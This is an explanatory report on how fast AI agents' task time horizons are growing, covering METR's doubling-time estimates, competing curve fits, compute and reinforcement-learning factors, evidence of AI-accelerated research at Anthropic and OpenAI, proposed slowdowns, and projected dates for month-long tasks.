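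With a discount of 10, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour benchmark horizon would mean an even chance of completing real tasks that take a little over an hour. A benchmark horizon of one working month would correspond to about two days of real work. An agent would need a benchmark horizon of about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to have an even chance of completing a real month-long project of the same kind. These estimates assume that the discount stays the same as tasks get longer, but no company has published success rates for real tasks longer than eight hours.

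Using a computer through its screen required a much larger discount in 2025. For research planning and similar work, no number has a sound basis, because the best models still fall short of the standard for an employee and nobody has measured how their results change with task length.

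## How fast the time horizon has grown, and along what curve

On METR's tasks, the best time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but about every three to five months when measured from 2023 or 2024. If agents' horizons on real work stay at a constant fraction of their horizons on METR's tasks, such as a tenth, both grow at the same rate, so a forecaster can estimate that rate without knowing the fraction. Forecasters can't tell from the results so far whether future doublings will take the same time, less or more. This uncertainty matters more for forecasting when horizons will reach many years than when they will reach one month.

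### Fitting the line

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling has the same height. It then fits a straight line to the points:

log₂(time horizon) = a + b × release date

The slope, b, is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time in months is 12 ÷ b. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about 1.76 doublings a year.

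The line uses only models that were at or near the record when they came out, because a cheap model with a short horizon isn't evidence of how good the best AI has become. This choice may make the line slightly too steep at the recent end. Models that were lucky in the tests are more likely to set records, and luck plays a bigger part for the newest models, whose horizons are the most uncertain.

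Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon. If a task suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the trend line without making it much steeper. Their 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days, about 19% either way, whereas a single model's horizon is often uncertain by a factor of two. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

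*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) later supported this. It allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed much more, by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. But the available data could not show whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. If it had, the human times for long tasks would be too short compared with the others, and the measured growth would be too slow.

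### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

A doubling time in days converts to yearly growth as follows:

growth per year = 2^(365 ÷ doubling time)

| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to April 2025 | TH1 | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4-fold | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold | METR |
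| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold | METR |
| 2023 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold | METR |
| 2024 to late 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | – | 10-fold | METR |
| 2024 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17-fold | METR |
| Up to November 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | About 3.6 months | – | 10-fold | Kinniment and colleagues |

Over two years, the time horizon grows 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

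Estimates for short periods are unstable because they depend on only a few models. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's estimate for the two years together, on the same suite, was 109 days, shorter than either of Greenblatt's figures.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting model. METR's TH1.1 horizons for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 are almost identical, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The horizon doubled about every four and a half months from the March version to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Counting from the November version gives a doubling time of three and a half months, because it leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely moved.

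### Why new tasks changed the rate

Switching from the TH1 task suite to TH1.1 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the two suites share 102 tasks.

The rate changed because the old and new models' horizons moved in opposite directions. From TH1 to TH1.1, the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is therefore 54 times GPT-4's on TH1 (5.7 doublings) and 91 times on TH1.1 (6.5 doublings). The two models were released just over 32 months apart, so the doubling time between them falls from 5.6 months to 5.0. The rest of the change comes from the models in between and from differences in which models METR tested. The TH1.1 trend uses only 11 record-setting models.

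The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval estimates how much the result would vary with a completely new set of similar tasks. Most of the tasks stayed in the suite, so a change this large is more surprising than it would be if all of them were new. This fits METR's suspicion that the added tasks differ in difficulty.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 didn't change, because the trend still uses the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and those early points largely determine the slope of a line fitted over seven years. The fit was slightly worse than before.

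METR's March 2026 correction to its curve-fitting program had a smaller effect. It lowered recent models' horizons by at most a third of a doubling. Spread over the nearly eight doublings in the 89-day estimate, that adds only about four days to the doubling time. The November figure of 3.6 months depends more on the tasks, because it combines two different kinds of task suite and the human times for TH2's longest tasks are estimates.

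### One line or two

If the doubling time is constant, growth is exponential and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than either linear growth, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year, or hyperbolic growth, in which it rises to infinity at a fixed date.

The newer models lie above a single straight trend line. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend by a margin that would occur by chance only about six times in 1,000. A line with a bend around 2024 fits better. The horizon doubled about every seven months from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4, and has doubled every three to four and a half months since late 2023. The bend roughly coincides with the first models that developers trained to reason at length before answering.

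Part of the bend may come from measuring task difficulty by how long tasks take humans. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, and the best models passed through most of that range in 2024. Their horizons would have grown quickly then even if their ability was improving at its usual pace. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because the best horizons are now far above 30 minutes.

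The curve may also have bent a second time. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which was two months older, but Lee warns that the jump could be a statistical artefact. Other evidence comes from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). This evidence covers one company and uses a different measure, so it doesn't establish a new doubling time for horizons.

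### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Growth could also be faster than exponential. In the simplest version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. If the first takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, then:

months for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) ÷ r

If T is four months and r is 10%, successive doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months, and so on. The table compares this shrinking doubling time with a constant one, starting from a 12-hour horizon.

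| Doublings | Time horizon | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.3 working months | 20 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 6 working years | 40 | 26.1 |
| 20 | 6,300 working years | 80 | 35.1 |
| 50 | 7 trillion working years | 200 | 39.8 |

The last column never passes 40. As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T ÷ r, which is 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the horizon becomes infinite 40 months after the start. The horizon after t months shows the same thing:

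time horizon = starting horizon × (1 − r × t ÷ T)^(−k), where k = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r)

At 40 months the bracket is zero, and a negative power of zero is infinite.

An agent with an infinite time horizon would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. It wouldn't necessarily be able to solve every problem, so the idea is less absurd than it sounds.

The date when the time horizon becomes infinite depends heavily on r, the percentage by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. It comes after 80 months if r is 5%, and after 20 months if r is 20%. But r matters much less for nearer targets. Going from a horizon of 12 hours to one of a working month takes about 15 months with a constant doubling time, 13 if r is 10%, and 11 if r is 20%.

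### Why the curve might steepen

The AI Futures Project gives three reasons to expect growth of this kind. The main one is that the general skills people use to manage long projects apply to projects of any length. The group therefore expects AI to need more new skills to get from a one-second horizon to a one-day horizon than from one year to 100,000 years, although both steps take about the same number of doublings.

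The group also reasons that if people have no fixed horizon, an AI that matches them would need an infinite one. Doubling at a constant rate would never get it there, so at some point growth would have to become faster than exponential. The group's last reason is that progress did speed up in 2024 and 2025, as this theory predicts.

METR thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon and that growth will eventually be faster than exponential. But it objects that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model is very sensitive to how much shorter each doubling time is than the last, and there is little data on that. This is a serious problem for forecasting a date, because the argument about general skills gives a reason to expect infinite horizons eventually, but doesn't show when growth will start to speed up. The argument would still be right if horizons doubled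 every four months for another five years and then grew much faster.

The speed-up in 2024 and 2025 is also weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating, because a single increase in the growth rate explains it equally well. The AI Futures Project itself mentions that training models to act as agents may have given a one-time boost by capturing the easiest gains, after which growth would slow.

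The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. A human-relative horizon, the task length at which AI stops beating people, becomes infinite once AI is ahead at every length. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the post's author defends a hyperbola for that measure but thinks METR's fixed 50% horizon is probably growing exponentially.

### The case for levelling off

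Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a plateau fits METR's data at least as well as exponential growth does. They fitted the horizons of 15 record-setting models with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then flattens out at a ceiling. In their fit, the curve reached its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper, on June 6, 2025. *Position*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the same claim.

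Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but this measure favors the sigmoid. The errors appear to be in minutes, which would make the sigmoid's typical error about five minutes. Mean squared error counts a five-minute miss the same for GPT-5, where it is about 4% of the horizon, as for GPT-2, where it is about 150 times the two-second horizon. The score therefore depends mostly on how well a curve fits the newest models and very little on how well it fits the early ones. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal proportional errors count equally, so it was bound to do worse on this score.

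Later results have also exceeded the curve. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point, and the best horizons in mid-2025 were around 100 minutes on TH1, so the ceiling must have been near 200 minutes. The data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, had a horizon of 289 minutes on TH1, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on TH1.1 three months later.

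Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and fits a separate sigmoid to each. In this model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and newer reasoning methods kept the horizon growing. The researchers prove that when the effects of several technologies multiply and level off one after another, their product can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. A long exponential trend could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, and would end if they stopped.

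The two-part model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then fell below it. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November shows no sign of a slowdown, though an average over a longer period could hide one of a few months. Ge and colleagues accept that continued exponential growth is plausible and that the data alone can't rule out either view.

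### Moss's reanalysis

Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), tested the competing curves more evenly. Moss estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, as exam designers do, and let ability follow one of four shapes over time. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, a quadratic curve speeds up, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off.

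All four fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well but produced very different forecasts. The table gives Moss's average dates for a 50% horizon, with 95% ranges.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
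| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

(The dates imply a calendar month of about 720 hours. On the straight line, a working month of 167 hours would come about nine months earlier.)

Excluding the saturating curve, the choice of shape moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by two and a half years. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warns that all these ranges are too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human times as exact. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date stayed close to Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

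A made-up example shows why such different curves can fit the same points. Suppose the horizon doubles eight times in 28.5 months. It could have doubled steadily every 3.6 months, or the first doubling could have taken five months and each later one 10% less, with the eighth taking 2.4. Both paths start and end at the same horizon, and halfway through they differ by a factor of less than two, which is about the usual uncertainty in one model's horizon. But the next four doublings take 14 months on the steady path and seven on the accelerating one.

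Thomas Kwa of METR replied that including older results, from GPT-2 in 2019 onward, should help to distinguish the curves. He expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full period best. Moss repeated the analysis with all the models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. But none of them fitted the bend in the trend well, and Moss didn't test a line with a bend, which looked better by eye. The result is therefore strong evidence that the data can't distinguish these four smooth curves, but weaker evidence about a bend followed by steady growth.

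#### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty might have a 25% chance on a much harder task of the same length and a 98% chance on a much easier one. Its average over those two is about 61%, because its chance can rise by at most 20 points on easier tasks but can fall much further on harder ones. If its chance on the average task were 50%, the gains and losses would cancel out.

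METR's staff disagreed. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, hard and easy, so its 80% horizon already allows for most of this effect. METR put the 80% horizon of one model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, at 42 minutes, while Moss put it at about 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. Moss agreed that METR's method measures more than tasks of average difficulty, but didn't accept that it fully averages over hard and easy ones.

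This dispute is mostly about how long the time horizon is at a given date, rather than how fast it grows. Even using Moss's lower 80% horizons delays the date when the horizon reaches one month by only one to two years, depending on the growth curve.

### Why a coming plateau is hard to see

A sigmoid's early part looks almost exactly like an exponential. If growth would be exponential without a ceiling, the sigmoid is:

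time horizon = exponential ÷ (1 + exponential ÷ ceiling)

While the exponential is far below the ceiling, the denominator is close to 1 and the ceiling has almost no effect. The horizon falls short of the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling that the horizon has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the horizon is 1% below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below.

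If AI systems could never get past a 50% horizon of one working month, a 12-hour horizon would be about 7% of that ceiling, so it would be only 7% shorter than on the exponential path. The doubling time would have risen from 4 months to 4.3. METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to detect either change. The horizon would not be half as long as on the exponential path until it reached 84 hours, nearly 15 months later, and even that gap is no bigger than the usual uncertainty for one model.

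With a ceiling of a year or a century, the shortfall today would be smaller still. METR likewise notes that small changes in the data greatly change the ceiling of a sigmoid fitted to its chart. The lack of any slowdown so far rules out a ceiling close to current horizons, such as the 200 minutes implied by Ge and colleagues' first curve, but not a ceiling of a month. Anyone who expects a plateau at a month has to argue from what would cause it, such as limits on computing power or training data.

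## What could speed up or slow down the growth

Time horizons have grown because developers trained models with more computing power, found better training methods and, more recently, used AI in their own research. A trend line combines the effects of all these causes, so it can't show what would happen if one of them changed. A shortage of chips would slow the growth, and more research by AI would speed it up. Companies or governments could also slow it on purpose.

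### Computing power

Computing power and time horizons both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so the growth in computing power may have driven the growth in time horizons. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out what would follow if it did.

In their model, an AI system's horizon depends on the computation used to train it, multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. After a short adjustment, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth in computing for experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, the result is:

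growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of research computing

Here c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's record. Suppose research computing grows fourfold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months. If computing growth then slows to twofold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles every 14 months.

The formula works only if each doubling of training computation multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation over about a 10,000-fold range of computation. The gains levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Llama models of every size were trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest. Adjusting for this raised the figure to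 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive. Their test also leaves out the more doubtful half of the model, which assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power and not on the number of researchers, human or AI.

OpenAI's 2025 spending projections implied that its computing power would grow at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. When the model uses those projections, AI's 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and its 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than it otherwise would. The delay is longer for higher success rates and longer tasks because AI reaches them after more years of slower growth.

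Both forecasts assume the old seven-month doubling time. If horizons instead double every four months, they will grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a working month by about the middle of 2027. A slowdown in 2028 would then mostly affect horizons much longer than a month.

A shortage of chips has already held back pretraining once. Each early GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used less for pretraining than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. Continuing the old pattern would have required at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, while OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Josh You considers a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic,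 since the supply of chips would have to grow tenfold a year. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, since supply would have to grow about fivefold a year.

Companies also need revenue to keep buying chips. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in three months in early 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Spending plans from 2025 may therefore turn out too low. But some of that growth came from taking market share from OpenAI, which can't continue indefinitely.

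### The shift to reinforcement learning

Some forecasters argued in 2025 that the fast growth since 2024 was temporary. Developers had begun to use much more computation for reinforcement learning, which had previously used little compared with pretraining. The amount used for reinforcement learning can grow much faster than a company's supply of chips only while it is a small share of the total.

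Suppose a developer uses 1% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Raising that to 10% increases the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase makes the two amounts equal and raises the total by 82%. A third would multiply the total by 5.5. If the recent growth in horizons came from the first two increases, it should return to the older trend once those are complete. Toby Ord has made a similar argument about the extra computation that reasoning models use while they answer.

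If the doubling time returned to seven months, going from 12 hours to a working month would take about 27 months, instead of about 15 at four months per doubling.

The main reply is that progress can come from other sources. Transformer's article describes the pause in larger pretraining runs as temporary, caused by the chip shortage and by cheaper ways to improve models. When the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out, developers can go back to improving pretraining, and OpenAI's 2026 figures suggest the company has already done so.

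The pattern of growth doesn't clearly show whether the recent speed-up comes from a lasting improvement in training or a one-time shift. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had both a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. A lasting improvement would produce a steeper trend, but so would a one-time shift that was still under way. Several other curves fitted any single measure about as well. Growth had not visibly slowed by November 2026, which counts somewhat against the one-time explanation, though its supporters didn't expect growth to return fully to its old rate until 2027.

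### What a capability index measures

Much of the evidence about recent acceleration comes from capability indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Like Moss's reanalysis, the ECI estimates model ability and test difficulty together. This lets researchers compare models that took different tests, provided that enough other models connect those tests, and add harder benchmarks when the old ones saturate.

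The points on an index have no natural unit, so forecasters often convert them into time horizons. With Naam's figure of five ECI points for each doubling of the 80% horizon, the conversion is:

horizon = known horizon × 2^(difference in points ÷ 5)

If one model has a measured 80% horizon of one hour and each doubling takes five points, a model 15 points above it should have a horizon of eight hours. If a doubling takes four points, the horizon would be 13 hours, and if it takes six, less than six hours. For a model 30 points above the measured one, the range is 32 to 181 hours. The error grows with the distance from the last model METR could measure, and forecasters rely on the conversion most when METR can't measure the newest models.

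The index scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Converted to a horizon with the five-point rule, that interval spans about 1.4 doublings, or a factor of 2.6. Any error in the rule itself would add to this uncertainty.

A fixed conversion also assumes that the index and the horizon speed up together, but Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best ECI score rose by 90% in April 2024, while that of METR's time horizons rose by 40% in October. The ECI covers many subjects, so rapid progress in mathematics can raise a model's score without helping it much on METR's software tasks.

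### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what they saw. It includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

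METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

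Anthropic put its earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year, which by Naam's rule means one doubling every 4.4 months. Growth 1.9 times as fast would mean a doubling every 2.3 months, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.9 months. That whole interval is below the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured across the industry. The conversion is too rough to replace a measured doubling time, because a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch's.

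#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR estimated that about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress came from its use of AI. If the pace doubled, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls the estimate very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR was confident that training computation had not started growing faster. Rodriguez explains in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being a cause, because Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at about the time the scores began to rise faster. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions because "people can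 spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in quick Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company equally fast. If half the time needed for an advance goes to experiments that the model can't shorten, speeding up the other half twelvefold makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast.

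Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. The inference depends on the code being as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

#### Ord's objection and the missing evidence

Toby Ord thinks the index scores exaggerate the change. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Anthropic's figures for its public models offer some support. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress, but the later Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. Mowshowitz replies that a single jump no longer fits the data once the newer internal models are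 included.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies instead that METR relied mainly on other evidence. Readers can't judge that evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

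METR says in its summary that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its team disagreed about them. Outsiders can compare the 1.9 with public test scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did this expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced. Outsiders have no comparable way to check the 80%, so a forecaster should treat it as METR's judgement.

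Money and other inputs could explain more of the speed-up than METR estimates. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but in Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress also depends on computation for experiments. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly enough to pay for more experiments, data and staff. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests.

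The index could also understate the speed-up. METR notes that AI's scores on maths benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the speed-up may not extend to long projects with little feedback.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, measures loss on the company's own code and calls it log-perplexity. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) is e^(−loss).

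| Model or range | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open maths problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction usually takes a larger increase in computation.

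The sevenfold figure is large partly because the loss had changed so little before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's models rose about a hundredfold, from 3.5 minutes to roughly six hours. Most of that growth must have come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Loss therefore has no fixed conversion to time horizon, and a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement doesn't imply the same acceleration in time horizon growth.

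Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artefact, and the company acknowledges that it had little text to test on. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so the chart could understate progress in the flat years and make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

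OpenAI also explains its acceleration differently from how METR explains Anthropic's. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But he adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and he thinks a burst of discoveries in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Each explanation could be right for the company it describes. The companies also measured different things, since Anthropic's index covers finished models and OpenAI's loss measurements cover only pretraining.

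### Whether the speed-up could keep growing

If the pace of progress doubled once, the doubling time would halve and then stay constant. It would keep getting shorter only if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner.

Whitfill and colleagues' paper includes an extended model with research labour, which shows what this depends on. Suppose AI supplies all the labour, in proportion to the quality of its algorithms A, and computing for experiments stays fixed. Their equation then gives:

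growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

Here α is the weight of labour in research as opposed to computing, λ is how much extra research effort helps, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if αλ is greater than β, but if αλ is smaller, progress slows down unless computing or human effort grows. Better AI can therefore speed up research for a while without causing a self-sustaining acceleration.

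METR saw no sign that a lack of ideas, computing power or data would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these limits changed several times during the study, though, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. METR also learned that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers, with a few signs that it was contributing independently.

A METR test from mid-2026 suggests that AI systems were still weak at independent research. According to The Decoder, six models tried to improve a highly optimised version of the NanoGPT speedrun, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimated that human researchers spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, so at the full budget the best agents were more expensive than people. The test was hard because volunteers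 had already found the easy improvements. It also did not include Anthropic's newer internal models.

### Deliberate slowing

People could also slow AI development on purpose. In a September 12 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve AI models more slowly so that safety work could catch up (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, and the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

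Pachocki has proposed a more specific rule, under which developers would agree on a limit, measured by loss and other figures, and not go past it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Companies use different training data and divide text differently, so they would first need a fair way to compare their models. Microsoft has at least published a comparable loss for its MAI-2 model, 0.819. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also questions whether rivals would accept such a cap. A limit on loss alone might do little to slow the growth of time horizons, which rose about a hundredfold while OpenAI's loss barely moved.

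Anthropic's actions show how uncertain these commitments are. Under its safety policy, the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time two years' worth of progress happens in one year. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it has crossed that threshold and is evaluating the implications. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also wrote in the filing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

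The effect of a deliberate slowdown on a forecast would depend on its form. If all development stopped for six months, every date forecast after the pause would come six months later. If companies stopped only their large training runs, researchers could keep improving algorithms and recover some of the lost time afterwards. If the pace of progress halved permanently, the remaining wait would double, so going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month would take 30 months instead of 15. METR's trend follows the best models from any company, so a slowdown at one company might not change it.

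Companies could also keep developing models but release them later. METR's chart uses release dates, so growth on the chart would slow while the models inside the companies kept improving at the old pace.

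## Turning the trend into dates, and how past dates have fared

If time horizons keep doubling at the recent rate, AI agents will have an even chance of completing three-month tasks like METR's in about October 2027. At the older, slower rate, they will reach that point in early 2029. Requiring higher reliability, or real work instead of test tasks, pushes the dates back, to as late as 2032 at the slower rate. Such forecasts have a short and mixed record. Some of the boldest from early 2025 overestimated progress at first, and several prominent forecasts for 2026 underestimated it.

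### Dates for a three-month project

The wait follows from the same formula as before:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

Three working months is about 500 hours. A reasonable starting point is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, it completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, though METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy. If its horizon was 16 hours, the target is 31 times as long, or 5.0 doublings. That would take 18 months at the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, 3.6 months per doubling, or 35 months at METR's rate for 2019 to 2025, seven months per doubling.

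| Requirement for a 500-hour task | Doublings | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on test tasks | 5.0 | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 80% success on test tasks | 7.0 | May 2028 | May 2030 |
| 50% success on real work | 8.3 | October 2028 | February 2031 |
| 80% success on real work | 10.3 | May 2029 | April 2032 |

The 80% rows start from the four-hour horizon that Naam gives for Mythos Preview. That is a quarter of the 16-hour horizon at 50% success, so reaching any given task length at 80% success takes two more doublings than at 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only an eighth of its 50% horizon, and with that ratio it would take three more.

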